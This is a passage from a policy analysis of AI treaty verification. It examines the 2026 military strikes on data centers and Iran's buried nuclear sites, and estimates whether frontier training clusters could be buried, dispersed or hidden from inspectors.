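Meanwhile, Iran has kept building underground. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, Iran blamed sabotage and announced that it would build the replacement inside the nearby mountains, at a site now known as Pickaxe Mountain. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. Iran has not let inspectors visit the site, according to Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026).

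Pickaxe Mountain may be too deep for existing American bunker-busting bombs. In July 2026 Trump named it as a possible target, and by September the United States was reportedly developing ways to strike it, according to Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026). The threat of a strike gives Iran a reason to dig deeper. Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the tunnels is a bigger problem for the IAEA than their depth.

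Another deeply buried site, near Behjatabad, lies halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Work there became visible in December 2025, six months after the first strikes. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reports that analysts do not know what the site is for, though one suggested a missile base. Satellite images show the construction at both sites, but outsiders cannot tell what Iran will do underground.

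### What the strikes destroyed and what they hid

Iran's access restrictions came in stages, and only some of them followed the bombing.

| Period | Main enrichment plants | Centrifuge workshops | Other declared sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to February 2021 | Inspected | Monitored | Inspected |
| February 2021 to June 2025 | Inspected | Closed to inspectors | Inspected |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Closed to inspectors | Closed to inspectors | Nearly all undamaged sites inspected |
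| Since February 28, 2026 | Closed to inspectors | Closed to inspectors | Only Bushehr inspected |

Inspectors kept visiting Natanz and Fordow during the years Iran was under threat of attack. The threat may have driven Iran to build Fordow in secret, but inspections at declared plants continued until the bombing began. Covert attacks on the program may have contributed to inspectors losing access to centrifuge workshops in 2021, but the collapse of the nuclear deal mattered at least as much.

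Supporters of force can point out that inspections had not stopped Iran from getting close to a bomb. In the four weeks before the strikes, Iran added 32.3 kilograms to its stock of 60% uranium, about three-quarters of what one weapon would need, and inspectors could only record it. The strikes then destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant that outsiders knew was operating. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that Grossi later said Iran was not actively enriching uranium, although the IAEA could not confirm this. The strikes may have set Iran back a year or two, which inspections alone would not have done.

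But the 2015 deal relied on limits to restrain enrichment, and on inspectors only to check that Iran was complying. They confirmed that it was until a year after the United States withdrew. It would be fairer to compare the strikes with a new agreement that included both limits and inspections, though nobody knows whether Iran would have accepted one in 2025.

Before the strikes, inspectors had checked all but 8 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60%, but now they cannot say where any of it is. The IAEA aims to verify such material every month, so by December 2026 it had missed about 17 checks. A small undeclared plant with surviving centrifuges might be enough to turn the stock into weapons material, and foreign governments would have to rely on their own intelligence to detect it. Their intelligence on Iran has often been good, and satellites have recorded vehicles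 at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran stored much of the uranium, but the images cannot show what the vehicles were carrying.

An attack on a declared data center could cause a similar accounting problem. If the owner then shut inspectors out, they could not tell which chips the bombs had destroyed and which the owner had moved. The surviving chips would be easier to find than uranium in one respect, because they need electricity and cooling to run, while uranium can sit unnoticed in a tunnel for years.

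## What did governments and companies do when data centers were attacked in 2026?

In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began their second war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and damaged a third in Bahrain. By October, Russia and Ukraine were also attacking each other's data centers. This record shows how owners responded when an enemy tried to destroy their computing power, but it covers only nine months, and as far as anyone knows none of the damaged buildings was training frontier AI.

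### Iran's attacks on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents storage and processing power to other businesses. It told customers that the strikes had damaged its buildings and disrupted their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems had caused more damage, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. In September AWS said it could not restore access to anything customers had stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

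Keeping a copy of the data in another region is a cheap form of dispersal, and it worked. It would protect the owner of a training cluster less, because much of the cluster's value is in its chips, and owners don't keep a spare set.

Iranian state media later published a list of "enemy" infrastructure linked to American companies, including Amazon, the chip designer Nvidia and the defense software company Palantir, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*. Iran seems to have picked these companies because they were American, not because of what they were computing. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could destroy.

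### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran also threatened a much larger site still under construction. In May 2025, the presidents of the United States and the UAE had unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. At full size, the campus would draw more than five times as much power as Colossus 2. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt, $30 billion cluster whose American partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

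In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target. It showed a map of the supposed construction site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public at the time. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

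The developers had therefore been discreet about the address before Iran threatened the site, but their discretion had not helped them. A construction project of this size is very hard to hide from a hostile intelligence service. In the earlier calculation, q (the chance that a rival finds a hidden site) was probably close to 1, so keeping the location secret offered almost no protection, and putting the address on an inspectors' register would have added little risk.

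### How the UAE changed its plans

Reuters reported on September 11 that the UAE was quietly revising the project, citing six people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four said the planned 26-square-kilometer campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials were also considering air defenses and putting some facilities underground. Those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, might go inside mountains in the north and northeast. Three sources said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling.

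According to these sources, the review began soon after Iran started firing on its Gulf neighbors. So the attacks seem to have prompted it, with the April video at most adding to the pressure.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" in line with security standards, but did not confirm or deny the redesign. Two people briefed on the project said the first phase would go ahead with some changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters could not determine how close officials were to a final plan or how much the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

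Construction has continued since then. On December 8, Khazna Data Centers, a G42 company, announced that it had finished the campus's first two buildings, which will provide 200 megawatts, and was preparing to start the next phase, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. G42 also gave the press a photograph, which companies do not usually do for a project whose existence they want to hide. Nagraj (2026) adds in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the developer is about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data center in Ajman, another emirate. That could be an ordinary commercial project unrelated to the redesign.

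Dispersal on this scale would not necessarily hide anything. If the UAE divided the remaining 4 gigawatts among 20 sites, each would still draw 200 megawatts, more than the Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. The American government would presumably know where the sites were, because the UAE depends on it for access to advanced chips. China might find it harder to learn about them. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, so fear of Iranian missiles would not be the only obstacle to an agreement that gave Chinese inspectors access to Emirati data centers.

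The UAE is treating AI facilities like other expensive infrastructure that it has reason to protect from missile attacks. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the head of Dubai Airports has said the city's planned new main airport may also have underground parts.

The attacks also have not persuaded Gulf governments to build less. Al-Eqtisadiah's *Gulf Data Center Projects Press Ahead Despite War Risks* (2026), in Arabic, reports that state-backed Emirati companies kept working on the campus after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the war. The Saudi company Humain still planned to build more than 6 gigawatts of capacity.

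In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables serving them would be targets if the fighting resumed. The threat depended on the war, not on how the chips were used, so the UAE could not make its data centers safer by training smaller models or letting Iranian inspectors in. It could only try to stay out of the fighting, which was largely up to other governments, or make the buildings harder to destroy.

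### Russia and Ukraine trade strikes

Russia began attacking data centers and other digital infrastructure in Ukraine in mid-September 2026, according to media reports cited in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). The attacks disrupted internet access and television broadcasts. But the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026) that Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage.

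On October 8, Ukrainian drones hit a data center in Sasovo owned by Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. The building stands next to workshops that supply the defense industry, so at first it was unclear whether Ukraine had meant to hit it (Feoktistov, 2026, *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner*). That evening President Volodymyr Zelenskyy described the strike as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Drones hit a second Yandex site, in Kaluga, on October 9 and a third, in Vladimir, on October 11.

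Ukraine then widened the campaign. On October 14 it struck a data center and AI hub that Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, was still building in the Saratov region. Four days later it hit a site in St. Petersburg that serves the social network VKontakte, and by October 26 it had also attacked facilities of the Federal Tax Service. The strikes appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Ukraine could have picked these targets for their value and still been retaliating. But because the campaign also hit the tax service, it looks more like an attack on Russia's digital economy in general than on AI specifically.

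The facilities that Ukraine hit in October accounted for about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). By November 10, Yandex had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud data and said the rest was permanently lost. Full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex had practiced for losing one of its six data centers, but not for losing three in four days.

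These sites were small compared with those used for frontier training. The Kaluga data center, Yandex's largest, has a design capacity of 63 megawatts, about a fifteenth of Colossus 2's.

Ukraine's retaliation did not immediately stop Russian attacks. On October 11, after the first two strikes on Yandex, Russia's defense ministry said its forces had hit more data centers overnight and that these served the Ukrainian military (Sputnik's *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026)).

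### Russia's advice to bury and camouflage

In late October, Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centers from drones and other aerial threats. The newspaper Kommersant obtained the document, and The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) describes its three categories of critical data center:

- K1: strategic facilities whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour
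- K2: facilities that support economically or socially important systems in a region or industry
- K3: corporate data centers whose loss would mainly affect the company

Russia's Digital Development Ministry wants owners of existing data centers to make them less visible from the air and surround them with layered defenses. It recommends that strategic data centers under construction be placed underground or in bunkers. The advice applies to planned, unfinished and working data centers, whoever owns them, and includes using electronic warfare equipment, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026). The ministry also proposed a coordination center to connect operators with the emergency services, the police and the military.

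The categories depend on how much the government and the economy need a data center, not on its ability to train AI. A cluster that only trained a company's language models might count as K3, and the advice to put data centers underground seems to apply only to K1. If owners follow the recommendations, Russia may move data centers that hold tax records underground before those that hold AI chips.

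Making existing sites less visible could matter more for verification. The advice is meant to protect sites from drones, but the cooling equipment that drone pilots look for also lets analysts estimate a site's capacity from satellite photographs. A cover that hid this equipment from Ukraine would also hide it from everyone else, even if the owner did not intend to deceive anyone about AI.

Some Russians have suggested going further. The state-owned telecommunications company Rostelecom talked with the mining company Norilsk Nickel about moving data centers underground. A regional governor proposed building data centers in open-pit coal mines and planting public parks on top as camouflage. Slashdot's *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Spur Hasty Russian Plans For Underground Data Centers* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that describes both ideas. The governor's proposal is the only one that would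 deliberately disguise a whole facility, though it is unclear how a park would hide the heat. There is no sign that work has started on either idea.

So far, operators have mostly taken simpler measures, such as putting up anti-drone netting. The full set could raise operators' prices by as much as 10%.

Russian companies could also temporarily lose control of their data centers to their own government, even without a Ukrainian attack. In late August, before the Yandex strikes, Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the state take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its owners fail to protect it from threats such as drones.

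### The state's claim on private data centers

On November 2, Putin ordered private data center owners to reserve 10% of their space and capacity for the state and gave them ten days to comply, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). The decree cites "unfriendly actions by certain foreign states" and lets a government commission decide when to use the reserve.

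The government apparently wants this capacity to keep approved websites running when it restricts the rest of the internet. Under the ministry's proposals, operators would have 24 hours to answer a request and would have to disconnect lower-priority customers if they had no room, according to Meduza's *Russian data center operators to be required to disconnect ‘non-priority clients’* (2026). On December 7 Putin signed another decree, which lets the state take temporary control of data centers whose owners fail to provide the 10%. Such control often leads to nationalization, according to Meduza's *Putin clears the way for state takeovers of noncompliant data centers* (2026).

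The strikes probably contributed to these decrees, since the first decree came within weeks of the strikes and refers to hostile foreign actions. But Russia was already tightening its control over the internet, and the government would have had a use for the reserved capacity even without the strikes. The decrees do not reserve any computing power for training AI.

The November decree also lets the commission authorize the use of data centers abroad, with the consent of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic intelligence agency. This is a big change for a government that has long insisted on keeping Russians' data in Russia, which is one reason the strikes did so much damage. Ukraine had already shown the advantage of storing data with allies. If Russia put AI chips abroad, the host country would have legal power over them, which could help or hinder inspectors, depending on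 the country.

Russia also has a national registry of data centers that the public cannot see. Inspectors would want this kind of list. Attacks on Russian data centers were not a reason for keeping it private, because the ministry launched the registry on March 1, seven months before the first Yandex strike, though the wider war may have been one.

### Where did Yandex's supercomputers go?

Yandex trained its language models on three supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov. Two were in Sasovo and the third in Vladimir, so Ukraine had hit the sites of all three by October 11. In June 2026 they ranked 101st, 134th and 161st on the public list of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers. They run on Nvidia A100s, older American chips that Russia would struggle to replace.

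Yandex had advertised these machines on its website in peacetime. By October 12, four days after the first strike, it had taken the page down and blurred the satellite images of its data centers on its own mapping service. Feoktistov found a copy of the page in a public web archive, and information about dozens of other Russian data centers was still freely available. Blurring the maps could not hide buildings Ukraine had already hit, but it may have made another attack slightly harder to plan.

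Outsiders then heard two incompatible accounts of the machines' condition. On October 15, the Russian-language outlet T-invariant reported that all three machines were out of service indefinitely. Four computing specialists told the outlet that the equipment was probably badly damaged, even where flames hadn't reached it. Yandex cools its servers with outside air, so fans could have drawn in soot, which conducts electricity and can short-circuit the boards. Cleaning could take months and replacing damaged chips years, according to Meduza's translation of the article, *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

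On October 26, Yandex commented on its three supercomputers for the first time. It said that they were undamaged and that it had removed them from their previous locations and was installing them at new sites, where they would resume training language models and supporting its services (Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026)). The company described the new locations as more secure but did not name them, and the machines were not yet back online (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026)).

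Neither account is very reliable. The specialists reasoned from the design of the cooling system, apparently without having seen the machines, and Yandex had customers and investors to reassure. The move is weak evidence for Yandex's version, because a company would be less likely to reinstall three supercomputers if most of the chips were ruined. But if the machines were undamaged, Yandex could presumably have easily said so earlier than 18 days after the first strike.

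This is a small version of the accounting problem in Iran. Outsiders knew roughly what chips Yandex had for training and where they were before October, but afterward they could not tell how many still worked or where the company had put them. One inspection could probably answer both questions by checking serial numbers and testing the chips, but nobody had the right to ask for one.

Yandex says it moved everything within 18 days of the first strike. The MIRI draft requires parties to update their registers of chips at least every 90 days, so a register could have listed the supercomputers in burned-out buildings for more than two months. If an agreement had been in force, its members would have needed an emergency rule, such as letting owners move chips out of a damaged building immediately and report the new location within a few days. Even then, an owner whose building had just been bombed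 might hesitate to tell anyone where the surviving chips were.

The three machines do not form a single cluster, so Yandex can put them in different places, according to a source close to the company. That makes them much easier to move than a frontier cluster whose chips all have to work together.

### How far had the responses gone by December?

| Who | Response | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
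| UAE | Spread most of the AI campus across the country | Dispersed | Proposed |
| UAE | Put some data centers underground or inside mountains | Hardened | Proposed |
| UAE | Add interceptors, jamming equipment and stronger concrete | Hardened | Proposed |
| Ukraine | Keep critical data on servers in allied countries | Dispersed | Done before the strikes |
| Yandex | Take down a web page and blur its maps | Concealed | Done |
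| Yandex | Move three supercomputers to unnamed sites | Concealed, possibly dispersed | Done, according to Yandex |
| Russian operators | Install anti-drone netting | Hardened | Done at some sites |
| Russian digital ministry | Make existing data centers less visible from the air | Concealed | Proposed, as official advice |
| Russian digital ministry | Build new strategic data centers underground | Hardened | Proposed, as official advice |
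| Rostelecom | Move some data centers underground | Hardened | Proposed |
| Russian governor | Build in coal mines, beneath parks | Hardened and concealed | Proposed |
| Putin | Reserve 10% of private capacity | State control | Ordered |
| Putin | Take over data centers that fail to protect themselves or provide the 10% | State control | Allowed by decree |
| Putin | Use data centers abroad | Dispersed | Allowed by decree |

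Hardening is the most common response in the table, but most of it is still only planned. Within weeks, owners had completed only cheap steps, such as hanging nets, blurring maps and moving small equipment. Burying a data center takes far longer than a few months, so it is too early to conclude that owners won't do it.

The difference between the two countries roughly fits the theory that states with better defenses are more likely to harden their facilities openly. The UAE can afford interceptors and has American forces on its soil, and it was planning to defend a publicly known project. Russia has too few air defenses to cover all its territory, and its ministry recommended making data centers harder to see as well as to destroy. But these are only two cases, and the governments differ in many other ways. Russia was also more secretive than the UAE before anyone attacked its data centers.

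### Attacks that compliance could not prevent

Neither Iran nor Ukraine demanded a limit on AI training, so their targets could not avoid attack by complying or admitting inspectors. These attacks therefore resemble the bombing of Osirak more than the threats that MIRI and the defenders of MAIM have in mind, and the responses to them may lead us to overestimate how much a well-designed threat would encourage hiding.

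The evidence is harder to interpret because there was no AI inspection regime, so nobody had to choose between protecting chips and keeping inspectors' trust. Yandex broke no agreement when it moved its supercomputers without saying where, and it would have had more to lose if other governments had treated an unreported move as a violation.

A threat to strike frontier training sites could also lead to more concealment than these attacks did. The Amazon and Yandex buildings mattered to their customers, but no government thought its survival depended on them. A state that believed it was close to superintelligence would spend far more to protect the project. It would also have more time to prepare if the threat came before construction began, as it did for the parts of the Emirati campus that were still undecided.

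Public reports also cover some responses better than others. Journalists can photograph netting and read decrees, but they would probably not learn of a well-hidden cluster. The UAE's decision about the remaining 4 gigawatts should be more informative than anything that happened in 2026, especially if the UAE announces where the new sites are.

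## Can a frontier training cluster be buried, dispersed or concealed?

Threats of attack weaken verification only if the threatened state can hide or protect its compute. That depends mainly on how large a cluster it needs, because many places that could hold 20,000 chips could not hold a million.

### How large would a hidden cluster have to be?

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that speed, 200,000 H100-equivalents perform 10^27 operations in

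10^27 ÷ (200,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

A cluster with a tenth as many chips performs a tenth as many operations in the same time. Each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so a cluster of about 200,000 chips draws about 280 megawatts and one of about 20,000 draws about 28 megawatts.

| Operations in 145 days | H100-equivalents | Power | Share of Colossus 2's power | What the total corresponds to |
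|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 200,000 | 280 MW | 30% | Ceiling in some other proposed agreements |
| 10^26 | 20,000 | 28 MW | 3% | More than most 2026 Claude models used |
| 10^25 | 2,000 | 2.8 MW | 0.3% | EU threshold for extra safety duties |
| 10^24 | 200 | 0.28 MW | 0.03% | Ceiling in the MIRI draft |

The MIRI draft's own calculations assume that each chip works about two and a half times as fast, so they reach its ceiling sooner.

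Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. A single site with 3% of Colossus 2's power could therefore have trained any one of the models below that threshold in under five months. Inspectors can't assume that a state needs one of the world's largest data centers to train a frontier model.

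But a project needs compute for more than its final training run. Researchers first test methods in many smaller experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A state that wanted its AI systems to do research would also need chips to run them. And to match Anthropic's results with so little compute, it would have to match or steal Anthropic's methods. A covert project might therefore need several times the 20,000 chips in the table, or much more time.

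A longer training run needs fewer chips. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that about 20,000 H100s could perform 10^27 operations in two years, using less precise arithmetic that doubles their speed. They would draw about 32 megawatts, but the project would have to stay hidden for two years instead of five months.

### Burial

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a frontier data center would not be worthwhile. They say construction could take three to five times as long as usual, adding several years, and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling the small installations that exist today. Enlarging the site later to hold ten times as many chips would be prohibitively difficult. Rivals could still hack the project, recruit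 its staff, sabotage it during the long construction, or threaten something else the state values.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't show how they calculated these figures, but their point about time is strong for a state in a race. If the record for compute at a single site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold in three years. A buried cluster designed to match the world's largest when digging began would open three years later with about 3% of the leader's compute. The owner could recover some of the loss by installing newer chips, but not most of it.

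The same delay matters much less if the state is secretly breaking a limit that others are keeping, because the frontier barely moves while it digs. The state may not need an enormous cavern either. At Colossus 2's cost per unit of compute, 20,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $650 million. Even if building underground tripled that, a large state could easily afford it.

Underground data centers big enough for a 28-megawatt cluster already exist. Lefdal Mine Datacenter occupies a former olivine mine on the Norwegian coast, cools its servers with water from a fjord, and has advertised a potential capacity of about 200 megawatts. Another Norwegian company, Green Mountain, runs one in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger. Colossus 2 has more than four times Lefdal's potential capacity, so these sites aren't evidence that anyone could bury the very largest clusters, but a state could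 put a smaller one in an existing cavity and avoid most of the digging.

A state that put a training cluster in existing data centers would still have a lot of building to do. Clancy and Naugle (2026) explain in *AI Sovereignty* that racks of current AI chips produce so much heat that they need liquid cooling, which older data centers may lack. Owners may have to upgrade those buildings extensively or build new ones.

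Burying a cluster in rock protects its chips from bombs but doesn't hide the construction. Trucks have to carry out rock and bring in transformers, pumps and servers, and satellites can record the digging, as they have at Pickaxe Mountain in Iran. Once the cluster is running, it needs a power line or its own generators, and nearly all the electricity leaves as heat. If cooling water warmed by 10°C carried that heat away, a 28-megawatt cluster would need about two-thirds of a metric ton of water every second, and a 280-megawatt cluster nearly seven tons. A uranium enrichment plant like Fordow gives off much less heat for a satellite to find than such a cluster, because centrifuges use little electricity.

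An attacker that can't reach the buried chips can still hit the entrances, the power supply or the cooling. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes data centers as costly to conceal, and says that underground construction and other hardening may not reliably protect them against sustained drone swarms or attacks on their power supply. Still, the chips in a buried site would probably survive such an attack, and the owner could resume training after repairs, whereas fire and water may ruin the chips in a surface building.

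Burial therefore protects a cluster from bombs better than it hides one from satellites. The underground sites that Emirati and Russian officials have discussed could be hard to destroy but easy to find. Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless want states to agree formally not to fortify data centers, because even a rumor of a bunker could convince a rival that a bid for dominance was under way.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that seabed sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are technically feasible only under demanding conditions. The main obstacle is that large training runs need constant hands-on maintenance. Underground sites are much easier to maintain. They may also be easier to detect once built, but their construction would be easier to hide.

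A large training cluster needs a lot of maintenance. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites Meta's report of 419 hardware failures in 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, a cluster of 20,000 would have nine or ten failures a day. Technicians and spare parts would have to keep arriving, and any of the technicians might tell others about the site.

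### Dispersal

Companies already train some frontier models across a small number of large, linked data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a more radical approach, in which many participants train a model together over the internet with no central control. Such training could involve thousands of small sites.

In the simplest method, every site has a full copy of the model. Each site processes different training examples and calculates changes to the model's parameters that would improve its answers. The sites then exchange these changes, average them, and apply the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical. Conventional training repeats this after every batch of examples, so a large run can involve hundreds of thousands of exchanges.

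Communication limits decentralized training because, in each exchange, the sites have to send each other about as many numbers as the model has parameters. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, each exchange over a typical home internet connection would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

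A rich company can solve this problem by laying its own cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt cluster divided among 23 sites in the eastern and midwestern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. The sites would have about five seconds to process each batch and a quarter of a second to exchange the results. A signal can cover the whole network in 24 milliseconds, so distance is not an obstacle, but each link would have to carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centers would cost to build, and would add at most five days to a 100-day training run.

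Dispersing a cluster in this way would not hide it. The smallest of the 23 sites would have 300 megawatts, nearly twice the power of Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, and crews would have to bury thousands of kilometers of cable along highways. An attacker would have to hit many sites instead of one, but inspectors could still find all the sites.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power, because long-distance links can fail, the engineering is more complicated, and every site needs its own permits. None of these drawbacks is very large compared with the value of a frontier cluster, so a government that feared an attack could probably persuade or pay a company to disperse its cluster.

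Researchers have also reduced how much training sites need to communicate. Google DeepMind's 2023 method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), has each site train its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before exchanging changes with the others, which cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. The loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, and a simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one site to get the same result.

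A newer version makes dispersed training better at surviving damage. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over connections that data centers can already get. In other tests, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% with conventional training. The system keeps training when it loses an entire site, and the site rejoins when it recovers. In simulations with high rates of hardware failure, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for the conventional method. Its designers were thinking of faulty chips, but the same resilience could keep a training run going after a missile strike.

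A model with 12 billion parameters is far smaller than a frontier model, and evidence from larger experiments is limited. The newsletter Import AI (2025) describes a Chinese team that trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 20 groups of eight chips. Its error score was 4.20, worse than the 3.90 from conventional training. The team didn't say how much data it used, so the test shows that the method runs at this size but not how good a finished model would be. The largest published run of the DiLoCo type, Covenant-72B, used about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, according to Rahman. That is less than half the MIRI draft's ceiling and about 1/200 of 10^26.

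At the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but doubts that the volunteers and small companies behind it will collect enough chips this decade. A government could buy or requisition the chips, so for a state the technical limits matter more than chip supply.

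Rahman, who works at MIRI, modeled those limits for a developer that used only clusters small enough to escape registration under the MIRI draft. The hardware would cost about $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 operations, $31 million for 10^25, and $3.8 billion for 10^26, because efficiency falls sharply as the runs grow. The largest run would need about 4,700 sites and would produce a model no better than one trained in one place with about 2 × 10^25 operations. The higher figures are rough because Rahman extrapolates far beyond any experiment, to as many as 250 times the number of copies tested.

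On these estimates, tiny scattered clusters are a serious problem for a ceiling of 10^24 and a much smaller one for a ceiling of 10^26. Medium-sized clusters are harder to dismiss. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centers, each with 5,000 chips and drawing about 6 megawatts. They think a state could probably hide any one of these data centers. If the split raised the cost of training by 30%, that would hardly deter a government determined to cheat.

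Hiding 20 sites is harder than hiding one. If a rival had an independent 10% chance of finding each site, it would have an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^20). Finding one would be enough to prove a violation, but destroying it would not stop the training, because the other 19 could continue. Dispersal therefore helps a state more against an attacker than against an inspector, unless the inspector can respond only by attacking.

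### Concealment

Public estimates of how easily a rival could find a hidden cluster depend mostly on the cluster's size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. They cite a test in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

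Cooling equipment explains most of the difference. A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents could fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it would need large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100-equivalents looks like what a hospital or supermarket might have. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive cooling.

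Deliberate concealment makes all of these harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. They base the 10-megawatt figure on a single analysis and say that intelligence agencies may do better. By their estimates, a state would struggle to hide the 280-megawatt cluster needed to perform 10^27 operations in five months. The 28-megawatt cluster needed for 10^26 operations falls in the uncertain range, and most Claude models released in 2026 took less training compute than that.

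A state could also leave the building in plain view and lie about what it does. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. Scher and Thiergart report that, as of 2024, ordinary computing accounted for more than 80% of data centers' power use. Satellite images might easily show a 28-megawatt site but not that the site was training a forbidden model.

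Electricity records could narrow the search. Parshall, at the Canary Institute, finds that only about 50 industrial sites in the United States use enough power to mask a cluster of 20,000 H100s, and all of them belong to heavily documented industries such as steel and oil refining. Smaller clusters could be hidden in many more places, but a project would need more clusters. For a run of 10^26 operations on clusters of 16 chips, Parshall estimates that fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. The American workplace-safety agency does about ten times as many. A run of 10^25 operations would need far fewer sites, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance of finding one.

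These numbers are based on the assumption that inspectors can trust the electricity data and that a visit always finds the chips. They apply to a government searching its own country for a company's secret project. A government hiding its own project would control the grid, the records and the visits. Parshall also leaves out power produced off the grid. The estimates are therefore little help in judging whether the United States could find a hidden Chinese cluster, or whether China could find an American one.

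To find hidden data centers, states would rely mainly on intelligence agencies, and outsiders know little about what those agencies can do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat finding hidden data centers as a separate problem from checking known ones. They describe the effectiveness of intelligence agencies, whistleblower programs and staff interviews as "unclear", partly because it depends on how many people know about a project and how loyal they are. Koopmanschap and Barten say that public information gives little basis for estimating the smallest site that intelligence agencies could find.

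There is even less evidence about how soon they would find it. Foreign governments exposed Fordow about three years after design work reportedly began, and American intelligence missed Iraq's centrifuge center at Rashdiya through the 1991 war. A large data center gives off more heat than either, but it might need less time to do its work.

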